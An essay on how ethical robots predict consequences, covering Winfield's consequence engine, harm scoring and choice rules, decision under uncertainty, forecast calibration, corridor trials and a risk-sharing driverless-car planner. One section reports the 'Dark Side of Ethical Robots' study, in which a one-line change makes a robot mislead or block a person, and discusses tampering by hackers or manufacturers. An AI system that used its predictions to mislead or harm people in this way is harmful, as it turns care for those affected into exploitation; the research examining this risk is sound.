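# Consequence prediction in ethical robots and how reliable it must be

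## How a robot can choose by predicted outcomes

Machine ethics is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. An ethical robot chooses its actions based on an explicit evaluation of what they do to others. A delivery cart that halts whenever somebody steps in front of it is not an ethical robot, because its designers thought about harm but the cart itself doesn't evaluate its actions. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents and reserved "explicit" for machines that can reason about ethics. The roboticist Alan Winfield classes his own robot as explicit in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), though he adds that its harm-minimising rules are hard-coded and that it cannot justify a decision afterwards.

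Winfield's robot chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, and this kind of choice has three parts. An outcome model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action in a given situation. A harm score turns that prediction into a number for each person or robot involved. A choice rule compares the numbers and selects an action.

The outcome model, the scores and the rule can each be wrong. If the scores treat a scratched casing as worse than a broken arm, or the rule ignores bystanders, someone reading the code can see the mistake and argue about it. Reading the code doesn't reveal a bad outcome model in the same way. Even with scores and a rule that every ethicist would accept, the robot can still hurt someone by choosing an action that would have been best only if its predictions had been right. Model error is the difference between what the outcome model predicts for an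 action and what would happen if the robot took it.

### A robot, a person and a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) combines the parts in a small example. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole that is a serious hazard to either of them. The robot can sense the hole and the person, and it has four possible next actions. For each action, it predicts what will happen to itself and to the person, then scores both outcomes on a scale where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.

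| Robot's action | Harm score, robot | Harm score, person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

The robot chooses by a single if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves her least unsafe. Her scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot chooses "ahead right", the action with the lowest score, and bumps into her before she reaches the edge. This action also scores 4 for the robot, although another would have scored 0. The rule follows the order of priority in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot protects people before itself.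 Winfield's group later tested the scheme with small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person.

The rule uses only the order of the scores. If her score were 1 or 9 instead of 4, the robot would still go ahead right. There is also no column for probability. Winfield and colleagues describe a 10 as "fatal", but they also assign it to "likely to fall into a hole", so one number combines the likelihood of the fall with its severity. This causes no problem as long as the robot treats its forecast as certain.

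Even with the same scale and rule, a wrong prediction can lead the robot to choose the wrong action. Suppose the person has seen the hole and is about to stop at the edge. Her true score under "stand still" is 0, but the robot's table has 10, so the robot knocks into her although she was in no danger. Now suppose the outcome model makes the opposite mistake and predicts that she will stop when she won't. Her scores in the table become 0, 0, 4 and 0, so the robot avoids the collision and she falls. Read literally, the rule would also permit "ahead" in this case, which drops the robot into the hole, because the rule uses only her scores once they differ. A working robot therefore needs a tie-break on its own score.

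### Duties need forecasts too

Few people have built a robot that follows duties instead of weighing outcomes, though such a robot might seem to avoid this problem. Winfield finds outcomes attractive because a robot can estimate them, and he thinks it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) presents its ethical layer, which evaluates a behaviour before the robot executes it, as appropriate for consequentialist ethics (theories that judge acts by their results), but allows that other systems are conceivable. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted about his robot, told him that any plausible moral theory must consider consequences at least to some extent.

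Her point applies even more strongly to the duties that people most want robots to have, because those duties themselves involve prediction. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. To obey the part about injury, the robot near the hole has to predict that moving right will end in contact. To obey the part about inaction, it has to predict both that the woman will fall if it stands still and that some other available action would prevent the fall. If she would fall whatever the robot did, its standing still would not be what allowed the harm. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, even classifies Asimov's laws as a consequentialist framework, and describes a later robot from Winfield's laboratory that implements them by attaching a large penalty to any predicted state in which somebody has broken one.

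Systems that look much more like rulebooks have the same dependence. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) compares several. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons vetoes any lethal action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, and then forecasts collateral damage. Arkin's team said a major assumption of their research was that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war, and their case studies supplied that information in advance. GenEth is a system that learns from professional ethicists which of two actions to prefer, but someone or something must first score each action on features such as harm to a patient.

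ETHAN is a program for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planner gives it candidate plans, with notes on the collisions or breaches of the Rules of the Air that each would involve, and ETHAN ranks the plans by an ethical policy. Its developers used model checking, a mathematical search through everything a program can do, to prove that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only when all the alternatives are worse. The proof assumes that the planner's notes are correct, so if the planner overlooks a collision, ETHAN can still select the colliding plan without invalidating the proof. Dennis and Fisher observe that the published case studies for such systems either gather their evidence by very simple means or use an "oracle" that provides it ready-made. Nallur reports a related limit in HERA, a project that can apply several ethical theories to the same graph of causes and effects.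 A person has to draw the graph beforehand, and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

### How much each kind of rule needs to know

Rules differ in how much forecasting they need. A rule against injuring people, without Asimov's clause about inaction, needs very little. The robot has to predict whether its own next movement will end in contact, but it doesn't need to predict where the woman will go after that. As the table shows, a robot following this rule lets her fall.

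Even this duty becomes harder to apply once contact is only probable. If it forbids any chance of injury, the robot can never move near people, but if it forbids only certain injury, it almost never applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others generally face this problem, and risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical. A designer can set a cut-off that forbids any action with more than, say, a 5% chance of injury. The robot must then estimate that chance accurately enough to tell whether it exceeds 5%.

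Outcome-based rules usually work with expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm score multiplied by its probability. To calculate it, a robot needs a probability for every outcome of every action. It also needs scores whose differences are meaningful, because the size of the 4 now matters, not just its place between 0 and 10. Suppose the woman has a 45% chance of falling if the robot stands still. Standing still will probably be harmless, but its expected harm is 4.5, compared with 4 for a certain bump. With these scores, intervening does less expected harm when her chance of falling is above 40%, so the forecast has to be accurate enough to show whether her chance is above or below that threshold.

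A designer who distrusts probabilities might prefer the minimax rule, which compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes and so needs less from the forecast. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, allows that it may give the best advice to somebody whose information is very poor. Her example is a doctor who doesn't know how likely the results of three treatments are, but does know that two of the treatments could leave the patient without the use of a hand. But near the hole, the worst result of standing still is a 10 and the worst result of the bump is a 4, so a robot using minimax runs into everybody who comes near, even people with a one in a thousand chance of falling.

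Risk-sharing rules take into account who bears the danger as well as how much there is, so they need a separate forecast for each person. Suppose a robot has two plans that could harm two pedestrians. The first gives one pedestrian a 20% chance of a harm of 10 and the other no risk. The second gives each of them a 10% chance of the same harm. Total expected harm is 2 under both plans, so a rule that only adds up expected harm ranks them equally, while a risk-sharing rule ranks the second higher because it spreads the risk evenly. If the outcome model is wrong and one pedestrian bears the whole 20% risk in the second plan, the total is still 2 and the adding rule's ranking is unaffected. But the second plan is then no more even than the first, so the risk-sharing rule ranked it higher by mistake.

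### What a correct choice is when the outcome is uncertain

A robot that acts on probabilities will sometimes make a sensible choice that causes harm. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such a choice is wrong, and their usual test case comes from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson. (Smith traces the structure of the case further back, to Donald Regan.) Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

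Jill should prescribe drug A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, while A has 90. Other philosophers have valued partial relief as low as 40, which still leaves A's expected value well above the others'.

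Drug A is certain not to be the best choice, because one of the other two, B or C, would do better. So it is bad advice, for Jill and for a robot, to do whatever is most likely to turn out best. Jackson's own reason is that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time" (quoted in Heydari Fard, 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*).

Philosophers distinguish three standards for what Jill ought to do. The objective standard requires her to prescribe whichever drug is actually the cure. The subjective standard requires her to do what is best given her beliefs, and the prospective standard requires her to do what is best given her evidence. The last two often agree for people but differ greatly for robots. A robot that always takes the action with the lowest expected harm according to its own outcome model meets the subjective standard every time,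 however bad the model is. The prospective standard is the useful one for judging a robot because it depends on whether the robot's sensor readings and other evidence supported the model's probabilities.

This is not settled, and some consequentialists still judge acts by their actual results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. If only actual results count, Alice acted wrongly, though she is not to blame. Smith criticises Michael Zimmerman's argument that Jill's case proves the prospective standard is the only correct account of obligation. She shows that the same reasoning, applied to her example of a doctor who has no probabilities, would lead us to reject the prospective standard in favour of minimax, and could presumably lead us to reject minimax as well. A robot's designer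 can accept this disagreement and still aim to reduce actual harm, while judging each choice by the evidence the robot had.

*Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman, 2006) raises a more practical objection. People turn to expected value because nobody can know the actual results of every option, but calculating it properly takes even more knowledge: all the options, every possible outcome of each, and a value and a probability for every outcome. Feldman notes that a real Jill could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs. The robot near the hole avoids this difficulty because its designers gave it a list of four actions and three levels of harm. It never scores actions they left out, such as shouting a warning.

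### Why one result proves little

A good choice can end badly, so a bad outcome is weak evidence that the forecast behind it was wrong. In Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, Bob is choosing between two procedures for a patient. One certainly causes 10 minutes of pain. The other causes none with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes with probability 0.1. He picks the second because its expected pain is 2 minutes rather than 10, but the patient suffers for 20 minutes. The forecast wasn't wrong, because an outcome with probability 0.1 should happen one time in ten.

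A good outcome is also poor evidence that the person choosing knew what would happen. If Jill had gambled on drug B and cured John, the cure would not show that she knew it would work. The robot's prediction is harder still to check because its own action prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. Once it has bumped into the woman, nobody can observe whether she would have fallen, so a rescue looks the same as a pointless collision.

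Judging an outcome model takes many forecasts and involves two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when it gives a 30% chance of a fall, a fall happens about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

An imagined trial shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. In the trial, 100 people walk towards a hole fitted with a safety net. The robot only watches, and 30 people step in. Model A gave every walker a 30% chance of stepping in, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the people in danger from the rest. Model B gave 40 of the walkers a 60% chance, and 24 of them stepped in. It gave the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them did. Model B is also calibrated, and it separates a risky group from a fairly safe one. Model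 C gave the same two groups 90% and 45%, so it discriminates exactly as well as model B, but its probabilities are far too high.

We can then remove the net and have the robot act on each model in turn with the same 100 people. The robot either stands still or bumps the person, whichever has the lower expected harm. We assume that a bump always prevents the fall and always causes the person a harm of 4.

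| Model | Chance of a fall it gives | People bumped | People who fall | Total harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for everyone | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| B | 60% for 40 people, 10% for 60 | 40 | 6 | 220 |
| C | 90% for 40 people, 45% for 60 | 100 | 0 | 400 |

With model A, the expected harm of standing still is always 3, which is less than 4, so the robot never intervenes. With model B, it intervenes only for the risky group and does the least harm of the three. (A model that knew exactly which 30 people would fall could reduce the total to 120.) With model C, even the safer group has an expected harm of 4.5, so the robot runs into all 100 people, 70 of whom would not have fallen, and does more harm than with model A, which cannot tell the walkers apart. Model C is also the only one under which nobody falls, so an inspector who counted only falls would rate it best.

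## The consequence engine: simulate, score, select

The three models in that trial were made-up percentages. Winfield's robots used a working outcome model, a simulator that tried out the robot's options while it was moving. He calls the whole design a consequence engine. His group tested it on small wheeled robots and then on humanoids, and in one case measured how far the simulator's predictions were from what the robots then did.

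### One cycle

At the start of each cycle, a tracking module measures the position and heading of the robot and everything else that moves. The engine copies this scene into a simulator, which already contains a map of the surroundings, a model of each robot's body and a duplicate of the robot's own control program. It then simulates the robot carrying out the first action on its list while the others move as their models predict. The result is a set of paths, with any collisions or falls along the way.

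An evaluator turns the simulated paths into numbers, and a separate block of logic applies the safety or ethical rule to them. The engine then resets the scene and simulates the next action. After simulating every action on the list, it passes the scores to the controller, which picks an action and carries it out. The engine then discards its results and starts again from a new measurement.

The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can drive without it. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes it as a governor that only rules actions out. Ruling actions out is enough for avoiding danger but not for a rescue, because nothing directs a robot on its way to its own goal into somebody else's path. For their rescue trials, Winfield and colleagues therefore added a term to the scores that favours moving towards anyone the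 simulation shows coming to harm. They report that the robot could manage without this term but reacts much faster with it.

The robot has to simulate, score and select within half a second. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate 300 s of movement in each 0.5 s cycle. That was enough to test 30 actions, looking 10 s ahead for each. Winfield and Blackmore (2022) still give the same budget eight years later in *Experiments in artificial culture*. In the rescue trials, each action was an instruction to drive to one point on a 6 by 5 grid. The grid covered a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and some of its points were inside the hole.

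The engine simulates each action as if the robot will stick with it for the full 10 s, although the real robot can switch every half second. A complete search would cover every sequence of 20 choices from 30 actions, about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> sequences, but the engine tries only 30. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, say that they have not solved this problem and that their version won't scale well to robots with more complex behaviour.

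### Saving one, and failing to save two

The 2014 trials used e-pucks, small two-wheeled research robots, in an arena of 2.2 m by 1.8 m. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, and the ethical robot's direct route to its goal ran through it. On its own, the robot drove round the hole every time. The researchers then added a second e-puck as a proxy human. This second robot started out facing the hole but could not detect it. It drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles at close range.

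As soon as the simulation showed the proxy falling in, the ethical robot left its route and drove across the proxy's path. The proxy's obstacle avoidance turned it aside, and the ethical robot returned to its own task. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues mention only "a number of experiments" without saying how many. The task was also less demanding than the one in the worked example, because the proxy's obstacle avoidance let the ethical robot save it without a collision.

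Winfield writes in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) that the group felt their paper needed more than a robot that worked, so they added a second proxy. Both proxies were the same distance from the hole and heading for it. Over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time for a rescue but lost that time by changing direction. When the group studied the videos, they saw the robot set off towards one proxy and turn towards the other almost at once. Winfield calls this dithering. If the two rescues have nearly equal scores, a slight swerve or a small measurement error can put the left one ahead in one cycle and the right one in the next.

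The robot can fail in such a run even if every forecast is correct. The proxy on the left would fall without help, and driving left for ten seconds would save it, but the robot never drives left for ten seconds. The fault is in selection, because the choice rule compares the scores afresh in each cycle without favouring a rescue already under way. A better simulator would not have fixed this, but tossing a coin and sticking with the result probably would have saved one proxy in most of the 14 runs.

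Most of the successes came from luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger for one proxy a cycle earlier and the robot set off before the tie arose. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but when two people are in equal danger, it is hard to think of an ethical theory that would object to the robot finishing the rescue it has started.

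### Humanoid robots and a shorter list

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One had the ethical layer, and the other served as a proxy for a person. In each experiment, the researchers designated one of two marked locations in the arena as dangerous. The ethical robot could walk at about 8 cm per second and the proxy at only 3, which gave the ethical robot a large speed advantage in a rescue.

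The NAO engine ran about once a second and did not use a grid. Dennis and Fisher point out that it sampled a few actions, whereas the e-puck engine evaluated every action on its grid. The NAO engine evaluated at most five destinations: the two marked locations and three points along the proxy's predicted path. It dropped any that the robot could not reach before the proxy did.

A short list saves computing time, but it lets the forecast affect both which actions the robot considers and how it scores them. The robot inferred the proxy's destination from the direction of its head, since both robots were programmed to look where they were going, and assumed the proxy would walk there in a straight line. If it had inferred the wrong destination, all three interception points would have been on the wrong path. The best rescue would then have been missing from the list, and the robot could not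 have chosen it however carefully it scored the options.

The score depended on where the proxy would end up. If *d* is its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous location, its safety score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>)

Unlike a harm score, this score rises with safety. It is 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm from it and more than 0.99 beyond about 71 cm. The robot counted only the proxy's safety unless the proxy's score was above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of more than 36 cm. It then also counted its own safety and whether it was obeying an order.

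Four experiments used the same code to test the resulting priorities. When the proxy stood still and gave no orders, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination and walked to the safe one. When the proxy ordered it to the dangerous location, the robot went. When the proxy headed for danger, the robot moved to stop it, walking closer to the danger than the proxy did. In the last experiment, the robot disobeyed an order so it could block the proxy, then went to carry out the order. These were demonstrations with a handful of trials, and the proxy always behaved as the model assumed.

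To prevent needless switching, Vanderelst and Winfield had the ethical layer override the robot's current destination only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. In a later test with two proxies, the robot still headed for one proxy and then switched to the other in three of five trials. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, says this test used the same code and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". One possible reason is that the score changes steeply around the 25 cm mark. Moving the predicted stopping point there by only 9 cm changes the score by more than 0.2, so a small change in the forecast can be enough to meet the threshold.

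In some of Winfield's experiments, the robot called out "danger!" and listened for a reply, which takes less effort than blocking someone's way. If the proxy answered that it had understood, the robot changed its model of the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let the proxy walk on. A shout like this would help the robot find out whether the woman near the hole has seen the edge.

### A crowded corridor

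The largest experiment with the engine used no ethical rule. Blum, Winfield and Hafner had one e-puck cross a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide among five others, which started at random positions and drove straight ahead until they had to avoid something. An action counted as dangerous if any other robot came within 22 cm of the crossing robot in the simulation. The logic then subtracted a penalty from the action's score, so large that the action could be selected only if every other action was dangerous too. The simulated robots reacted to the walls and to one another, so the engine could predict, for example, that two of them would meet and that one would turn into the crossing robot's path.

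For comparison, the researchers ran the same trials with a robot that headed straight for the far end and relied on infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres. They did 54 repetitions with real robots and 88 entirely in simulation.

| Mean per run | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
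| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

The improvement is large, and the longer run time doesn't explain it. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 5 s in danger per real run without the engine and about 0.6 s with it. But "danger" here only means that another robot was near. The simpler robot also avoided collisions, and nobody had programmed it to keep 22 cm away from anything. With the engine, another robot was within the safety radius 2.0% of the time on real robots, and the figure was above zero even in simulation. Winfield's 2018 summary overstates this result when it says that the likelihood of another robot coming within that radius "falls to zero".

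In the simulated trials, Stage both predicted the outcomes and produced them, so the engine's outcome model matched its world almost perfectly. The 0.35% figure from those trials is therefore roughly what remains when prediction is as good as it can be but the robot has only a short list of destinations to choose from. On real robots the figure was 2.0%, about six times higher, probably because of the reality gap, the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the physical world behaves.

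The difference of 1.7 percentage points is a rough estimate of the reality gap's effect, because the real and simulated trials differed in more than the quality of the forecasts. Blum and colleagues call the two sets of results remarkably close, and without the engine the danger figures do agree to within chance, but the run times differ. Without the engine, the simulated robot took 25.3 s to cover the same 1.93 m that the real one covered in 19.6 s, so it was on average about a fifth slower.

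Blum and colleagues also left 10–20% of the simulated runs out of their analysis, because a flaw in the virtual infrared sensors had made robots get stuck on walls or, occasionally, on each other. They say that these runs do not affect the analysis's statistical validity, but that holds only if the runs were otherwise like the rest. If they made up 15% of the total and were as dangerous as runs without the engine, including them would raise the simulated figure from 0.35% to about 3.6%, above the real robots' 2.0%. They were probably not that dangerous, but the 0.35% figure describes only the runs in which the simulator worked properly.

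### Measuring the prediction error

Danger in the corridor measures the outcome model's accuracy only indirectly, because a wrong prediction doesn't affect the danger unless it changes which action the robot chooses. Blum and colleagues also measured the predictions directly. They recorded the paths of six e-pucks that drove around the arena for 489 s, going straight and avoiding obstacles. They had the simulator predict the robots' paths from different moments in the run, over various lengths of time. They then compared each predicted path with the real one and divided the accumulated error by the length of the real path.

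The result looks bad for very short projections because the error is divided by a tiny distance. For longer projections, the median error grew linearly. The researchers had expected the simulator's inaccuracies to grow roughly with the square of time, so they looked for another cause and found it in the tracking system. Its coordinate system was set using a ground plate placed by hand, which was misaligned by about 3°.

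The simulator took the robots' positions from the tracking system and the walls from its own map, and the two were misaligned by three degrees. Over a wall 2.2 m long, a rotation of 3° about the middle moves each end by nearly 6 cm, more than a quarter of the safety distance. A simulated robot would then reach the wall too early or too late, turn at the wrong spot and drift further from the real path with every second. Blum and colleagues judge this error to be far larger than the simulator's own and call it the most probable explanation for the inaccurate predictions. They infer this from the straight-line growth of the prediction error and from recorded paths that visibly failed to line up with the walls.

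An outcome model with accurate physics can still predict badly if it starts from a wrong picture of the scene. The engine restarts its simulation every half second, which helps with some of these errors. As the ethical robot gets closer to the proxy, each new simulation covers a shorter period, so errors that build up over time shrink. Winfield and colleagues credit this for the reliable interceptions, even though the model wrongly assumed that the proxy would drive in a perfectly straight line. Restarting doesn't correct a misplaced wall, because each new simulation puts it in the same wrong place.

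### What made the task easy

Apart from that tilt, the robots had almost ideal information. Motion-capture cameras around the arena located every robot with very little noise, so the e-pucks never had to recognise anything with their own cameras. The researchers wrote the map into the simulator by hand, and the 2014 robot could not respond to changes in its environment. Each simulated proxy ran the same control code as the real one, and the robots were of the same make. Only one robot at a time had an engine. When Winfield later put engines into two robots that met head-on, each sometimes mispredicted the other.

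The proxy's low speed also helped. In the hole trials it covered 0.7 m in the 10 s that the engine looked ahead. A person walking at a normal 1.4 m per second covers that distance in half a second, which is one cycle of the engine. Blum and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They present the corridor experiment as a proof of concept, compare its robots to pedestrians absorbed in their phones, and say that the gap between their models and real people in a museum is particularly big.

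Engineers no longer have to write the simulator by hand. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes robots that use the same loop with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts an action's results. The robot's control policy proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the system selects the sequence with the most favourable outcome. *WAtcher* (2026) uses such predictions for safety. It generates the images the robot's camera would record during a proposed movement, and a separate component uses them to score the risk of each step and of the whole movement from 0 to 1.

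Learned models also let researchers replace the predictor without changing anything else. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) kept the same five sources of proposed actions and the same scoring network, and replaced only the world model with one trained to represent the effects of actions more faithfully. On ALOHA-2, a two-armed robot, the success rate rose by 8.4 percentage points on average. The tasks had nothing to do with ethics, but the comparison isolates the world model's contribution, which the corridor experiment could not do.

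### The same forecasts under a harmful rule

It is also possible to replace the rule and keep the outcome model. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tried this with the two NAOs in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory version, two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The robot knew which was correct, but the proxy human did not.

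The robot had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or stay where it was and point to either. It inferred which button the proxy was approaching from her direction of movement, and it assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. The score for each of them was the same S-shaped function as before, now applied to the final distance from the incorrect button, so a greater distance scored higher.

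The researchers then built three robots that differed in one line of code. The ethical robot picked the action with the highest score for the human (*q*<sub>h</sub>), the competitive robot picked the one with the highest score for itself (*q*<sub>e</sub>), and the aggressive robot picked the one with the lowest *q*<sub>h</sub>. They ran each robot six times, three with the proxy starting towards the correct button and three with it starting towards the incorrect one.

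| Robot | She starts towards the correct button | She starts towards the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing, and she gets it right | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | Walks to the correct button and blocks her | Walks to the correct button and lets her get it wrong |
| Aggressive | Points to the incorrect button, and she switches | Does nothing, and she gets it wrong |

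Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising. A forecast connects actions with outcomes but doesn't rank the outcomes. The ethical robot can use the prediction that the woman will follow a pointing arm to help her, and the aggressive robot can use it just as well to mislead her. A more accurate forecast would help both robots. Near the hole, a robot with the reversed rule would stand aside when it predicted that the woman would fall and run into her when it predicted that she would stop safely.

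In a 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. By 2018 they had concluded that the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They worried most about hackers, but also about dishonest manufacturers and settings that users could change. One remedy they considered was to have the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check would disable the robot, while in the 2018 version the robot would carry on without explicit ethics. They doubted that either approach would stop a determined attacker.

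They grant that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that an ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules, so a tiny change has a large effect. This argument has some merit. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer of a design meant to be open to inspection, so an attacker can also see where to look.

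But removing the ethical rule would leave most of the danger in place. The robot in the corridor had no such rule, and it still predicted where five others were going. Reversing the sign of its penalty for close encounters would make it seek them out. A driverless car that predicts pedestrians' movements to avoid them has the same weakness, whether or not its designers call its rules ethical.

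## Ethical planners that weigh probabilities

Winfield's engine simulated one future for each action and scored it as if it were certain. A planner can instead consider several futures for each action and weight each one by its probability.

When a planner weighs probabilities, its outcome model can fail in two new ways. It can leave out a possible future, or it can include the right futures with the wrong probabilities. How much either mistake matters depends on how the planner combines the futures. One design steers a simulated driverless car by distributing risk. Another chooses between plans by checking how well someone could defend each one afterwards.

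### A car that shares out risk

A driverless car has a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts more risk on the cyclist, and moving left puts more on the car's own passengers. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to show that choosing a path also means choosing who bears the risk. He notes that people tend to prefer cars that protect their own passengers, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars.

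*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) presents a planner meant to share risk fairly. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the one with the lowest cost function value. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm.

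The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. For each one, it gives a most likely path, with a normal distribution (a bell-shaped spread of probability) around each future position. The planner uses these to calculate how likely the car is to overlap with them at each moment. The probabilities account for uncertainty about other road users' paths, but not for errors in the car's sensors and steering.

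The harm estimate starts from how sharply a crash changes a road user's velocity. For road user A in a crash with B, this change is

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the collision angle. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 m per second, her velocity changes by 9.5 m per second and the car's by only 0.5. Harm is then

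*H* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>)

The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on the area of impact. *H* represents the probability that the crash causes a serious injury, so the harm score is a forecast. The researchers deliberately didn't rank death against a lifelong disability, and the score doesn't take age or gender into account.

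For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm at each moment of a trajectory and takes the highest product as the risk. It doesn't add the products, because the moments are not independent. A pedestrian in the car's way at one moment is probably still there at the next. But taking the maximum can underestimate the risk. If the chance of a collision is 2% at each of five moments, the chance of a collision at some point could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and the planner uses 2%.

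### Four principles and a limit

Four terms turn these risks into a cost. In the table, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the risk to road user *i*, *n* is the number of road users, and *r*<sub>i</sub> measures how responsible that person is for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

| Principle | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | *J*<sub>B</sub> = Σ*R*<sub>i</sub> / *n* | Average risk |
| Equality | *J*<sub>E</sub> = Σ\|*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>\| / number of pairs | How unevenly the risk falls |
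| Maximin | *J*<sub>M</sub> = (largest *H*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *γ* ≥ 1 | The worst possible harm |
| Responsibility | *J*<sub>R</sub> = Σ*r*<sub>i</sub>*R*<sub>i</sub> | Risk to people who helped to cause it |

The planner adds them up with weights *w*:

*J*<sub>Risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

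The last term makes the planner give less weight to somebody who, for example, breaks a traffic rule by running into the road. Equation 7 in the preprint has *J*<sub>B</sub> in this term, which would cancel the first term, but the text makes clear that the responsibility cost *J*<sub>R</sub> belongs there.

There seems to be a second slip in the printed formula for *J*<sub>R</sub>, which, unlike the formula for *J*<sub>B</sub>, doesn't divide by *n*. With four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, one person's risk would count 0.25 times in the first term and −0.5 times in the last, so the planner would gain by endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say their design prevents this, which is true only if both sums have the same divisor.

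Like the minimax rule, the maximin term ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.8 is penalised more heavily than a 2% chance of a harm of 0.2. The exponent *γ* reduces the term's influence but doesn't make it depend on probability. The term depends instead on which collisions the outcome model treats as possible. A normal distribution never falls to zero, so strictly speaking every road user could be anywhere, and nearly every trajectory could end in a terrible crash. The term is therefore useful only if collisions below some probability are ignored, and moving that cut-off can change the car's path even if every forecast stays the same.

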